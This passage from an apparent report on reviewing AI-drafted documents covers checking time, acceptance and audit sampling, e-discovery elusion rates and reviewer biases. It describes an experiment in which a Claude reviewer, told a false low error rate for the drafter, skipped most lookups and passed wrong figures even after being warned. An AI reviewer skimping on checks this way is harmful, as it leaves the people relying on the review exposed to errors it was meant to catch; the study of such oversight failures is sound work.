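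The rates of reversed changes and of fixes after acceptance stayed flat. The company may have been checking too much and been right to cut back, or reversals and quick fixes may be a poor measure of the errors reviewers missed, since a bad design may take years to cause trouble. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in reviewers' attention in open-source projects. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Reviewers may therefore have been commenting about as much as before, but on far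 more code.

Some projects have moved towards more review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked changes submitted by AI agents to open-source projects. Early in the study, projects accepted more than half of them without review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human changes. The median time before acceptance rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. These projects seem to have started with too little checking and corrected it as they gained experience. However, the fall in unreviewed changes doesn't show how closely reviewers checked the rest.

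### Trusting the drafter too much

The best checking time depends on the true error rate, but the reviewer can act only on an estimate. Suppose the drafter errs in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Including repairs, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft. The extra escaped errors cause a loss of about 46 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes, none of which would appear on the reviewer's timesheet.

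Overestimating the error rate does much less harm. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is wastes about seven minutes per draft in total. Lijo concludes that if reviewers must misjudge a drafter, they should err towards suspicion. The exact losses depend on the assumptions above, but for any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate will check no more than one who knows it, and will let through at least as many errors.

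Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer. One Claude model drafted briefs with nine figures each, covering the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. A second Claude model reviewed the briefs and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

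In the main test, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and none at all in 29 of the 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in nine of the 12 briefs that contained one, or 22.5% of all briefs. Based on the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses.

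Lijo then repeated the test with a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The warning made little difference. The reviewer still made 7.0 fewer lookups than with the true rate and missed errors in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

Across all three versions, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it opened a line that exposed it, and missed it only in briefs where it had opened no such line. Warning the reviewer to be careful is therefore a weak remedy, since it missed errors by not looking. Withholding the drafter's record from the reviewer may work better. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information restored detection, while warning about it did not.

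In a separate test where the stated error rates were true, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually, as the formula recommends. In 96% of the reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. It switched from nothing to everything somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile, so it had apparently done the arithmetic in its instructions. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

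The experiment tested one model as a reviewer and no people. The errors were artificial, and few human reviewers work from set prices for their time. The closest evidence on people that Lijo discusses comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The consultants using GPT-4 may have trusted it too much or decided that avoiding a mistake in an experiment wasn't worth much checking, and the data fit both explanations.

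### The price of lighter review

A reviewer who wants to stop checking a drafter needs evidence that its error rate is below the threshold. The reviewer can get it by thoroughly auditing a series of drafts and finding no errors. If the error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold, this chance must be at most 5% when *q* equals the threshold. The number of clean drafts needed is about 3 divided by the threshold.

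With the 0.85% threshold, the reviewer needs to audit 352 drafts, all on the same kind of task, and find no errors. If audits catch only nine errors in ten, the number rises to about 390. If an error that escapes review wastes 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.08% and the reviewer needs about 3,600 clean audits.

By comparison, twenty clean drafts in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 14%. A senior who relaxes after twenty clean papers from a staff auditor is also relying on other things, such as having trained the person, and a person's record predicts their future work better than a model's does. An AI can produce 352 drafts in a day or two, but auditing them at half an hour each would take 176 hours. The firm might recover those hours if it then uses the model for thousands of similar drafts. It will probably never recover them on market-entry reports,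 which it may write five times a year and which differ every time.

Lower-stakes work can be reviewed more lightly. In Lijo's experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so about 67 audits with no errors would have been enough to justify dropping it. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, although the briefs shared source material and so weren't fully independent. In another test, Lijo compared this drafter plus a reviewer against the stronger model working alone. Neither let an error through, but drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The review was unnecessary in that test, but Lijo had to audit the briefs to know that.

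### How review time limits the gain

If a firm reviews everything, review time limits how much AI can speed up the work. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated this for 220 tasks drawn from real professional work. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Even if the AI were perfect and instantaneous, the expert would finish at most 3.7 times as fast.

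GPT-5, one of the best models at the time, needed about four and a half minutes per task, so on generation time alone it was 90 times as fast as a human expert. Experts preferred its work to a human expert's in 39% of comparisons. If the reviewer redoes all the remaining tasks from scratch, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, or 1.39 times if the reviewer keeps asking for new attempts. Lijo points out that these results depend on the assumption that the reviewer fully redoes every failed draft. If fixing a failed draft can take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, the speedup with one attempt is between 1.12 and 3.56 times. With the weaker GPT-4o, reviewing and redoing took longer than doing the work by hand.

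The 109 minutes are a stand-in for review time, since Patwardhan and colleagues used the time that experts took to grade a task for the first time. Graders compared rival pieces of work, which may take longer than reviewing one, but they weren't going to put their names to the result, which may have made them quicker. The calculation understates the gain from AI by ignoring the review that a human's draft would have needed anyway. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the gain. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts catastrophic.

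Newer measurements suggest that review still takes up much of the time AI saves. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares records of experts doing the same 220 tasks with and without Claude. Those with Claude took about 23% less time, including prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Different people did the two versions, which may explain some of the difference. The work done with Claude also seems to have been better. In an AI judge's ratings, another AI system matched it only about half as often as it matched the unassisted work. The experts with Claude may have spent some of the time they saved on quality.

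In auditing, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports that AI agents typically complete a working paper in 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors would need an estimated 2 to 12 hours. Those estimates exclude senior review and corrections, so they show only how soon the papers would reach the senior. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from first review to acceptance. In a survey described in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, workers estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. These are the workers' own guesses, and people often misjudge both numbers.

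Suppose a consultant would need three weeks, or 120 hours, to write the market-entry report by hand. If the partner spends 25 hours checking all 300 claims, the firm can finish at most about five times as fast with AI. If a claim-to-source table cuts the checking to 12 hours, the limit rises to about ten times as fast. A faster model would barely change either limit, because the agent already drafts the report in less than an hour.

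## Checking a sample of a long document

A partner who can't spare 12 hours for the market-entry report, let alone 25, might check 30 of its 300 claims, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes a claim. If all 30 are true, the partner will be inclined to trust the other 270. Factories, auditors and litigators also often rely on samples, but they mostly work with large collections of similar items in which a few errors do little harm. A report is a small collection of very different claims, and one false claim can ruin it.

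### Bullets and invoices

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws items at random from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch depending on how many of them are defective. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from a handbook by the US standards agency, gives testing bullets as the original use of the method, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised. A bullet can only be tested by firing it, so an army that tested them all would have none left, but if it tested none it might discover the bad ones in battle.

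*Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the simplest plans, which specify how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to allow. Designers first have to decide what share of defective items makes a batch good or bad. They often then choose these two numbers so that a good batch has a 5% chance of being rejected and a bad one has a 10% chance of being accepted. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether to accept the batch, not to estimate its quality.

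Auditors use samples to estimate the total error in an account. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. The auditor multiplies this by 20 to get an estimate of $60,000 for the whole population, then compares the estimate with the tolerable misstatement, which is the most error the account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. If that limit is $50,000, an estimate of $10,000 is reassuring, but an estimate close to the limit is not.

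Auditors also sample records to test whether a client's staff followed a procedure, such as approving each payment. Suppose the auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in a sample of 60. Under AS 2315, the auditor may treat the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% as acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). If the auditor finds two failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

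The 60 payments can represent the others because payments are much alike and each had a chance of selection. Sixty is enough because a few failures are tolerable. According to IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard, the size of a large population, here the total number of payments, has little or no effect on the sample size needed. For small populations, sampling is often less efficient than other ways of getting evidence.

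The partner can draw claims at random too, but there are only 300, and they can be as different as a founding date and an import tariff. There is also no obvious error rate to tolerate, because even one false claim in a hundred is too many if that claim is the tariff.

### Documents set aside in a lawsuit

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may hold millions of documents, so its lawyers use search terms or software to pick out the ones worth reading. They set aside the rest, which they call the null set. Some documents in the null set are still relevant. Their share of the set is called the elusion rate, and lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the set.

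The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), required such a sample after a keyword search. The sample had to be large enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents even for a very large pile, according to Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search*. The drug company that had to read the sample objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it. The court reasoned that lawyers must certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that their disclosure is complete, and that a sample helps support the certificate, but it did not demand a perfect search.

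Two percentage points is a wide margin when relevant documents are rare. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case, Philip Favro describes a discard pile of 590,706 documents. Lawyers read a random 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) of 0.08%. That is far below the 2% Favro gives as an example of an agreed benchmark, yet it implies that about 490 relevant documents remained in the pile. A single search for emails that mentioned neck fans and either of two men's names then found 28 documents, all relevant. Favro also ordered the company to review the results of a further search.

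The random sample helped estimate how much the lawyers had missed, but the targeted search was far better at finding it. The estimate also didn't show whether the missed documents were critical to the case, a limit of elusion rates that Mondaq's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* notes.

Lawyers can also draw a sample from the wrong place. The law firm Redgrave LLP compared an AI review of about 45,000 documents with a conventional one, in which 24 people read documents selected by software. A sample of the documents the software had discarded contained no relevant ones, so the software calculated that the conventional review had found 100% of the relevant documents. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions, the estimate was 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that human reviewers had wrongly marked relevant documents as irrelevant.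 The first sample could not include those documents because the software had not discarded them.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical case in which the same mistake makes a true figure of 37% look like 76%. Courts in recent lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices have required samples from all the piles. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods. A partner could make a similar mistake by sampling only from the claim-to-source table, since the drafter may have left some claims out of it.

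Legal sampling also depends on a yes-or-no question, whether a document is relevant, and reviewers disagree even about that. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, estimate that if two competent reviewers each pick out 100 relevant documents from the same collection, only about 67 will be on both lists. Cameron argues that the method doesn't extend to summaries and chronologies, because there is no answer key to check them against. In the market-entry report, a partner can mark a market size as true or false, but the inference that the market can support a third large supplier is harder to mark, and two partners may well disagree about it.

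### Thirty claims out of 300

Suppose a report contains *N* claims, of which *F* are false, and the partner checks *n* of them at random. If the partner recognises every false claim in the sample, the chance of finding none is

P(clean sample) = C(N − F, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 300 claims, three false ones and 30 checks, this simplifies to

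(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) ≈ 0.73.

The first fraction is the chance that the first false claim is among the 270 claims the partner doesn't check. The other two are the chances that the second and third are also among them. The sample therefore contains no false claims about 73% of the time, even though the report has three.

| Claims checked | Time at five minutes each | Clean sample if 1 claim is false | If 3 are false | If 15 are false |
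|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 hours | 90% | 73% | 20% |
| 60 | 5 hours | 80% | 51% | 3% |
| 100 | 8.3 hours | 67% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 189 | 15.8 hours | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three false claims, the partner must check 189 claims, or 63% of those in the report. Checking that many gives a 25% chance of finding all three. If 15 claims are false, 54 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

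If three of a document's 300 claims are false, the sample of 60 that would satisfy an auditor will include none of them about half the time. The auditor's reasoning is sound, because the sample is meant to rule out an error rate of 5%, and three in 300 is only 1%. Ruling out much lower rates takes much more work. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes the same difficulty in legal review, where random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer.

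### What a clean sample proves

In practice the partner doesn't know how many claims are false and has to estimate the number from the sample. If 30 checked claims all turn out to be true, the partner can be 95% confident only that fewer than 28 of the 300 claims are false.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, propose a more direct measure, the predictive value of a pass. It is the probability that a document contains no false claims, given that a sample of its claims was clean. Suppose a document is sound with probability *p* before any checks, and a bad document passes with probability *q*. A sound document always passes, so by Bayes' rule,

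predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

Bańka and Chudziak set *p* to one half, so the reviewer starts with a 0.50 probability that the document is sound. In one comparison, a bad document has two false claims and the reviewer checks five claims. If the document has ten claims, a bad one passes with probability 0.22, and a document that passes is sound with probability 0.82. If it has 80 claims, a bad one passes with probability 0.88, and a document that passes is sound with probability 0.53, only 0.03 higher than before the checks.

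The longer document has the same two false claims as the shorter one, plus 70 more true ones. Five checks cover half of the short document but only 6% of the long one, so the reviewer is much more likely to miss both false claims. Sound documents always pass at either length, so when bad documents pass nearly as often, a pass hardly helps to tell them apart. The overall pass rate rises from 61% to 94%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in quality.

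This can happen without anyone padding a document on purpose. An AI drafter can easily add a page of true background, which would even help the document meet a limit on the percentage of false claims. Bańka and Chudziak recommend limiting the length of documents or increasing the number of checks as they grow. With two false claims, keeping the predictive value at 0.8 takes five checks in a ten-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim one. Keeping it at 0.9 takes seven and 53 checks, respectively.

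How confident the partner should be before accepting a report depends on the stakes. If the client would lose nine times as much by acting on a bad report as it would gain by acting on a sound one, the partner should accept the report only if the probability that it is sound is at least 0.9. If the partner starts at a probability of 0.5 and assumes that a bad report has three false claims among its 300, reaching 0.9 takes 156 clean checks, or 13 hours. Thirty clean checks raise the probability only to 0.58.

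Even that may be too generous, because a 300-claim report probably starts with a less than even chance of being free of error. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, only about 5% of such reports are entirely true. After 30 clean checks, the probability that the whole report is true rises only to 6.6%, because each of the other 270 claims still has a 1% chance of being false. A partner who didn't know the error rate could lower their estimate of it after a clean sample.

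Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on documents assembled from labelled claims in two public datasets, and the results matched it closely. A close match was likely, because the simulated checker used the labels to identify false claims. They also assumed that checks are perfect and that all claims are equally important. A real reviewer sometimes misses an error in a claim they check, so a real pass is usually worth less than the formula suggests. They did not test AI-written documents or human reviewers.

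The loss of information was much smaller when the number of false claims grew in proportion to document length. With about 20% of the claims false, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 in 10-claim documents to 0.76 in 80-claim documents. Small samples are therefore still useful for detecting drafts with many errors.

### Errors that come in groups

These calculations hold whether the false claims are scattered or bunched together, provided that the partner draws each claim at random from the whole report. It is more convenient to choose six pages at random and check everything on them, which also makes 30 claims at five per page. But then it matters a great deal where the errors are. If the report has 15 false claims, the chance of finding none is:

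| Where the 15 false claims are | 30 claims drawn at random | 6 whole pages drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of 15 pages | 20% | 16% |
| Five on each of 3 pages | 20% | 72% |

IAASA warns auditors that a block of adjacent items is rarely a good basis for conclusions about the whole, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere.

Errors in AI drafts are often likely to cluster. If the agent misreads one table, every claim based on that table may be wrong. If it never opens a file, as happened in many of the runs Smyth and colleagues studied, anything it writes about its contents is suspect.

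Errors can also bunch in particular reports. An average of three false claims per report could mean three in every report, or 30 in one report out of ten and none in the other nine. Thirty random checks will expose a report with 30 false claims about 96% of the time, but one with three only about 27%. A modest random sample is therefore a good safeguard when a drafter is usually reliable and occasionally goes badly wrong, but it will miss most of the errors when every draft has a few scattered ones.

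### Checking the claims that matter most

Under AS 2315, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one large enough that an error in it alone could equal the tolerable misstatement. They sample only from the rest.

The partner could do the same with the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false, such as the tariff, the licence rule and the size of the market. If there are 40 of them, checking them all takes at least three hours and 20 minutes, and longer if several are legal questions. The partner would then be certain to check the tariff, whereas a random sample of 40 claims would include it only 13% of the time.

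It is hard to know which 40 claims to check. Invoices have amounts printed on them, but the partner has to judge a claim's importance from the report itself, and an error can make a claim look less important than it is. If the draft wrongly says that importers need no licence, the recommendation won't discuss licences, and the claim will look like a passing detail. The partner could ask the drafter to rank the claims by importance, but a drafter that misunderstood the licence rule would probably rank that claim low. However well the partner chooses, the 40 checks provide little evidence about the other 260 claims.

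Auditors have a compromise called monetary unit sampling. They draw dollars at random and examine the invoices that contain them, so a $100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a $1,000 one, but the smaller invoice still has a chance. A partner could similarly give each claim a weight of 1, 3 or 10 and draw claims in proportion to their weights. The weights would be guesses, but a claim the partner underrated could still be drawn.

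### Sampling by type

Another option is to divide the claims into groups and sample each group separately. For example, IAASA notes that auditors may group unpaid customer balances by age when they test the company's estimate of how much it will lose. If the items within each group are similar, a smaller total sample can give the same assurance.

In the market-entry report, 200 claims are figures and quotations, and 100 are legal propositions, inferences and other claims that are harder to check. Suppose the partner expects most of the errors to be in the second group and makes all 30 checks there. If all three false claims are in that group, the chance of missing all three falls from 73% to 34%. But if they are all among the figures and quotations, the partner will miss them all.

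A sensible partner would therefore check some claims in every group. The partner could group claims by something other than type, such as whether their sources are missing from the agent's log.

IAASA points out that the results for one group apply only to that group. Twenty correct quotations, for example, are no evidence that the legal propositions are sound. With many small groups, each sample may also be too small to support any conclusion.

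### Following one conclusion back to its sources

The partner can choose one conclusion and check everything it depends on, instead of checking separate claims. Suppose the report recommends entering the market because the client could reach €20 million in sales within three years. The partner finds the calculation behind that figure, then its inputs (market size, growth rate and expected market share), and then the source of each input. If the conclusion depends on 25 claims, this takes about two hours.

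This method can reveal errors that checking each claim separately would miss. For example, the market size and the growth rate may each match their sources, but one may cover electric bicycles and the other all bicycles. A partner using it also sees how much the conclusion depends on each claim, so they can spend longer on the assumptions that would change the answer.

But a sound chain of evidence for the sales forecast doesn't show that the section on regulation is sound. The 25 claims are connected and may share a few sources, so, like a block of adjacent pages, they are a poor sample of the report. The partner could choose the conclusion at random from the important ones, which would at least prevent the drafter from preparing one section more carefully than the others, but the sample would still contain only one conclusion.

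Tracing also leads the partner only to the sources the drafter used. If the drafter relied on a weak market survey and ignored a better one, the forecast may be wrong even if every link to its sources is sound.

### Widening the check after an error

Suppose the partner finds one false claim in the sample of 30. That rate suggests about ten false claims in the whole report, though anything from one to about 40 would be consistent with the result. If the partner has only that claim corrected and then accepts the report, any other false claims will remain in it.

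The audit standards require auditors to do more than correct the errors they find in a sample. Under AS 2315, an auditor who finds more errors than expected should revise the risk assessment and consider changing other tests that relied on that assessment. IAASA requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of each error. If several errors share a feature, such as a location, product line or period, the auditor may extend the check to every item with that feature.

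For an AI draft, the common feature might be a source, a search, a definition or a stage of the work. For example, the €410 million figure for electric bicycles came from a table that also covered ordinary bicycles and parts. The partner can use the claim-to-source table to find and check every other claim based on those data. The partner should also look for calculations that used the figure, which may not cite the original data directly.

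The Irish standard allows an auditor to treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the auditor must do extra work to become highly certain that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. The rule is useful for a reviewer who is short of time and would like the error to be isolated.

Factories often decide in advance when to widen a check. Under one double sampling plan, an inspector examines 36 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if none is defective. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 59 and accepts the batch only if the two samples together contain no more than three defective items. Factories can also adjust their checks to the results of earlier batches. SQC Online describes a standard under which inspectors take larger samples after a history of poor batches and accept batches more readily after a history of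 good ones.

A partner could set a similar rule before opening the report. After one error, the partner would check every claim that its likely cause could also have affected, plus another 30 chosen at random. After a second error with a different cause, the partner would check the whole report or send it back. If the drafter rewrites the report, the partner needs a new sample, because the old one provides no assurance about the new text.

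The advantage of this approach is that the partner spends less time checking good drafts than bad ones. Its main weakness is that it depends on finding the first error. With three scattered false claims and an initial sample of 30, the partner finds none of them 73% of the time, and so never widens the check. The total time is also hard to predict, so a partner with a deadline that afternoon may be reluctant to follow the rule.

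### What a sample of claims can't find

A sample drawn from the report can include only what the drafter wrote. If the client needs a licence and the report never mentions it, the partner could check all 300 claims, find them all true, and still miss the omission.

Auditors have the same problem with missing bills. AS 2315 states that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so the auditor must sample from a source that would include them, as in the search for unrecorded liabilities. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor might sample shipping documents and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

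One such source for an AI draft is the list of documents that the agent opened but did not cite. Like the lawyers' discard pile, it may contain something that was wrongly left out. The partner could draw 20 of these documents and look for facts that contradict the report or are missing from it. But the list leaves out any document the agent never found. Grossman and Cormack criticise legal teams that leave a similar gap by checking the documents they reviewed but not those that an earlier search had excluded.

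The partner therefore also needs a list that the drafter did not make, such as the client's original questions, a trade register of competitors or the customs authority's checklist for importers. The partner looks in the report for each item, or for a random sample if the list is long. If the checklist includes an import licence and the report doesn't mention one, the partner will find the omission in a few minutes.

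## Reading the draft, and what reviewers miss

The sampling calculations assumed that the partner recognises every false claim they check, but reviewers often miss errors in text they have read. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report.

### Nine errors in each paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial of this kind with 607 peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. One group received face-to-face training after the first paper, another received a self-taught package, and a control group received no training.

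Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and that the standard deviation for the first was 1.9. Reviewers therefore varied a lot, and finding one major error was about as typical as finding four. The training had only a slight effect.

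The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Some reviewers probably rejected the paper because they found the error. Others may have disliked the paper and then looked harder for reasons to reject it.

A partner has more at stake than a journal's reviewer and can question the drafter. The planted errors were also flaws in method, so the trial is a better guide to conceptual errors than to wrong figures, which a reviewer can check against a table. But suppose the partner has an independent 30% chance of catching each conceptual error, and the market-entry report contains three. The partner then has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of reading all 60 pages and finding none of them.

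### Confidence and accuracy

Missed errors would do less harm if reviewers knew which of their judgments were unreliable, because they could then look again or ask a colleague. A reviewer is well calibrated if about 80% of the judgments they feel 80% sure of are right. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, tested staff and senior auditors and found them overconfident in their judgments about errors. Neither rank nor the type of error made a difference to their overconfidence. The overconfidence about mechanical errors is a little surprising, since one would expect auditors to know whether they had matched a figure to an invoice.

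Suppose the partner judges the 40 most important claims in the report, feels 95% sure of each judgment, and so expects to be wrong about two of them. If the partner is right only 85% of the time, six are wrong, and the partner feels just as sure of those six as of the other 34.

### Knowing who wrote it

Reviewers read a draft differently when they know the person who wrote it. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, compared reviewers who knew the drafter with reviewers who didn't, on two types of error. A classification error is a wrong decision about one item in a sample, such as putting an invoice in the wrong year. A conclusion error is a wrong conclusion about the whole population, such as deciding that recorded liabilities are complete when they aren't.

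Reviewers who did not know the drafter redid more of the work but found no more classification errors. They may have redone the wrong items, or redone the right ones and repeated the drafter's mistake. On a complex task, reviewers who knew the drafter found more conclusion errors than those who did not, but on a routine task the two groups did equally well. Knowing where a colleague tends to go wrong may help a reviewer most when there are many places to look for errors.

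The drawback is that reviewers may judge a draft partly by who wrote it. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, studied real audit teams whose firms had rated each member as outstanding or average. Each manager evaluated memos by two of their own seniors, one outstanding and one average, first with the seniors' names on them and later without.

Average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos higher when they could see the names, but saw no difference between the memos without them. Outstanding managers showed no such bias. Either the memos were about equally good or the average managers could not tell which were better. All the managers read the unnamed versions second, and may have read them more carefully.

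*A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* varied a subordinate's work history and found a similar effect of reputation. The effect was as strong among people outside accounting as among accountants. An AI model also has a reputation, from benchmarks and from the reviewer's own experience with it. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect when they labelled code revisions as human or AI work, but such a label doesn't tell the reviewer how good the particular drafter is supposed to be.

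### Starting from a finished conclusion

A drafter works from the evidence to a conclusion, but a reviewer usually reads the conclusion first and so tends to check whether the evidence is consistent with it. A consistent draft can still be wrong. If an AI has counted ordinary bicycles as part of the electric-bicycle market, the market size, growth rate and sales forecast may all agree with one another, and a partner who reads for contradictions would miss the error.

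An experiment on inventory shows that a written conclusion doesn't always sway the reviewer, and that knowing about the drafter's bias can make things worse. Frank and Hoffman (2015), in *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, gave reviewers a judgment that seemed inconsistent with the working papers. The American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought* describes the design. The participants were 119 managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of more than nine years of experience. They read about a client that made electronic components, whose main competitor had developed a prototype that might be better and would sell for about 20% less. If the client's parts would now sell for less, the client might have to write down its inventory, which means reducing the inventory's value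 in its accounts.

Half the managers reviewed a senior's recommendation that no writedown was necessary, and the other half reviewed a recommendation to write down $1.2 million. Within each half, the researchers told some of the managers how the senior felt about the client's controller, who runs its accounting. The senior who wanted no writedown had worked with the controller at another company and really liked him. The senior who wanted the large writedown had found him arrogant and unpleasant. The managers then gave their own figures for the writedown, which averaged:

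| Senior's recommendation | Managers who knew nothing of the senior's feelings | Managers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| No writedown | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Among managers who didn't know about the senior's feelings, the two averages were about $64,000 apart, and the senior's recommendation had no significant influence. Among those who knew, the gap was about $315,000, so they moved towards the recommendation even though they had good reason to discount it.

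Auditors know that such bias is possible. In a separate test, 38 of 40 experienced auditors said there was at least some chance that personal feelings would distort a drafter's judgment, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more. Frank and Hoffman attribute the result to an "ironic rebound", in which people have to keep something in mind in order to ignore it. Researchers have seen the same effect in jurors told to disregard a piece of evidence. Managers may also have picked up some of the senior's liking or dislike for the controller. They are less likely to have treated those feelings as evidence about the client, because the senior had known the controller at a different company and the background material described the client's staff as competent.

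A general notice that AI can make mistakes is much vaguer than a remark about one person's feelings, so the experiment doesn't show that such notices backfire, but it is another reason to doubt that awareness is enough protection. Lijo's warning to an AI reviewer not to trust a drafter's stated record also made little difference.

The managers without the extra information did well, but their task was easier because they had only about 500 words of background to read. A partner can't keep the evidence for 60 pages in mind at once, and is more likely to rely on the conclusion to make sense of it.

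### Errors that leave nothing to notice

Omissions are harder to catch than false claims because nothing in the draft points to them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a binding precedent that the draft never mentions. It argues that a lawyer can find the missing case only by redoing the research. It gives the example of a New York judge who complained of AI-generated filings that ignored controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. Such a filing may cite only real cases and quote them accurately.

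Omissions may also be more common than invented content. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation of software that writes up medical visits. Clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences of its summaries and found an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content. The paper suggests that clinicians may be less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes, but it doesn't measure this.

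In the closest measurement, however, reviewers were no worse at spotting omissions than factual errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors, so they missed most of both. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes this result in a collection of published figures on how well people detect omissions.

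The physicians may have done equally well on omissions because a message to a patient is short and they already know what a good answer contains. A partner reading about an unfamiliar market has a much weaker idea of what is missing. Other figures in the same collection also suggest that how many omissions reviewers find depends on the task. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half of the omissions, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats even this as an optimistic upper bound. In a study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, but a reader could detect these omissions from the text itself.

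Journal reviewers seem to do worse. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Such deficiencies are mostly details that the researchers should have reported but left out.

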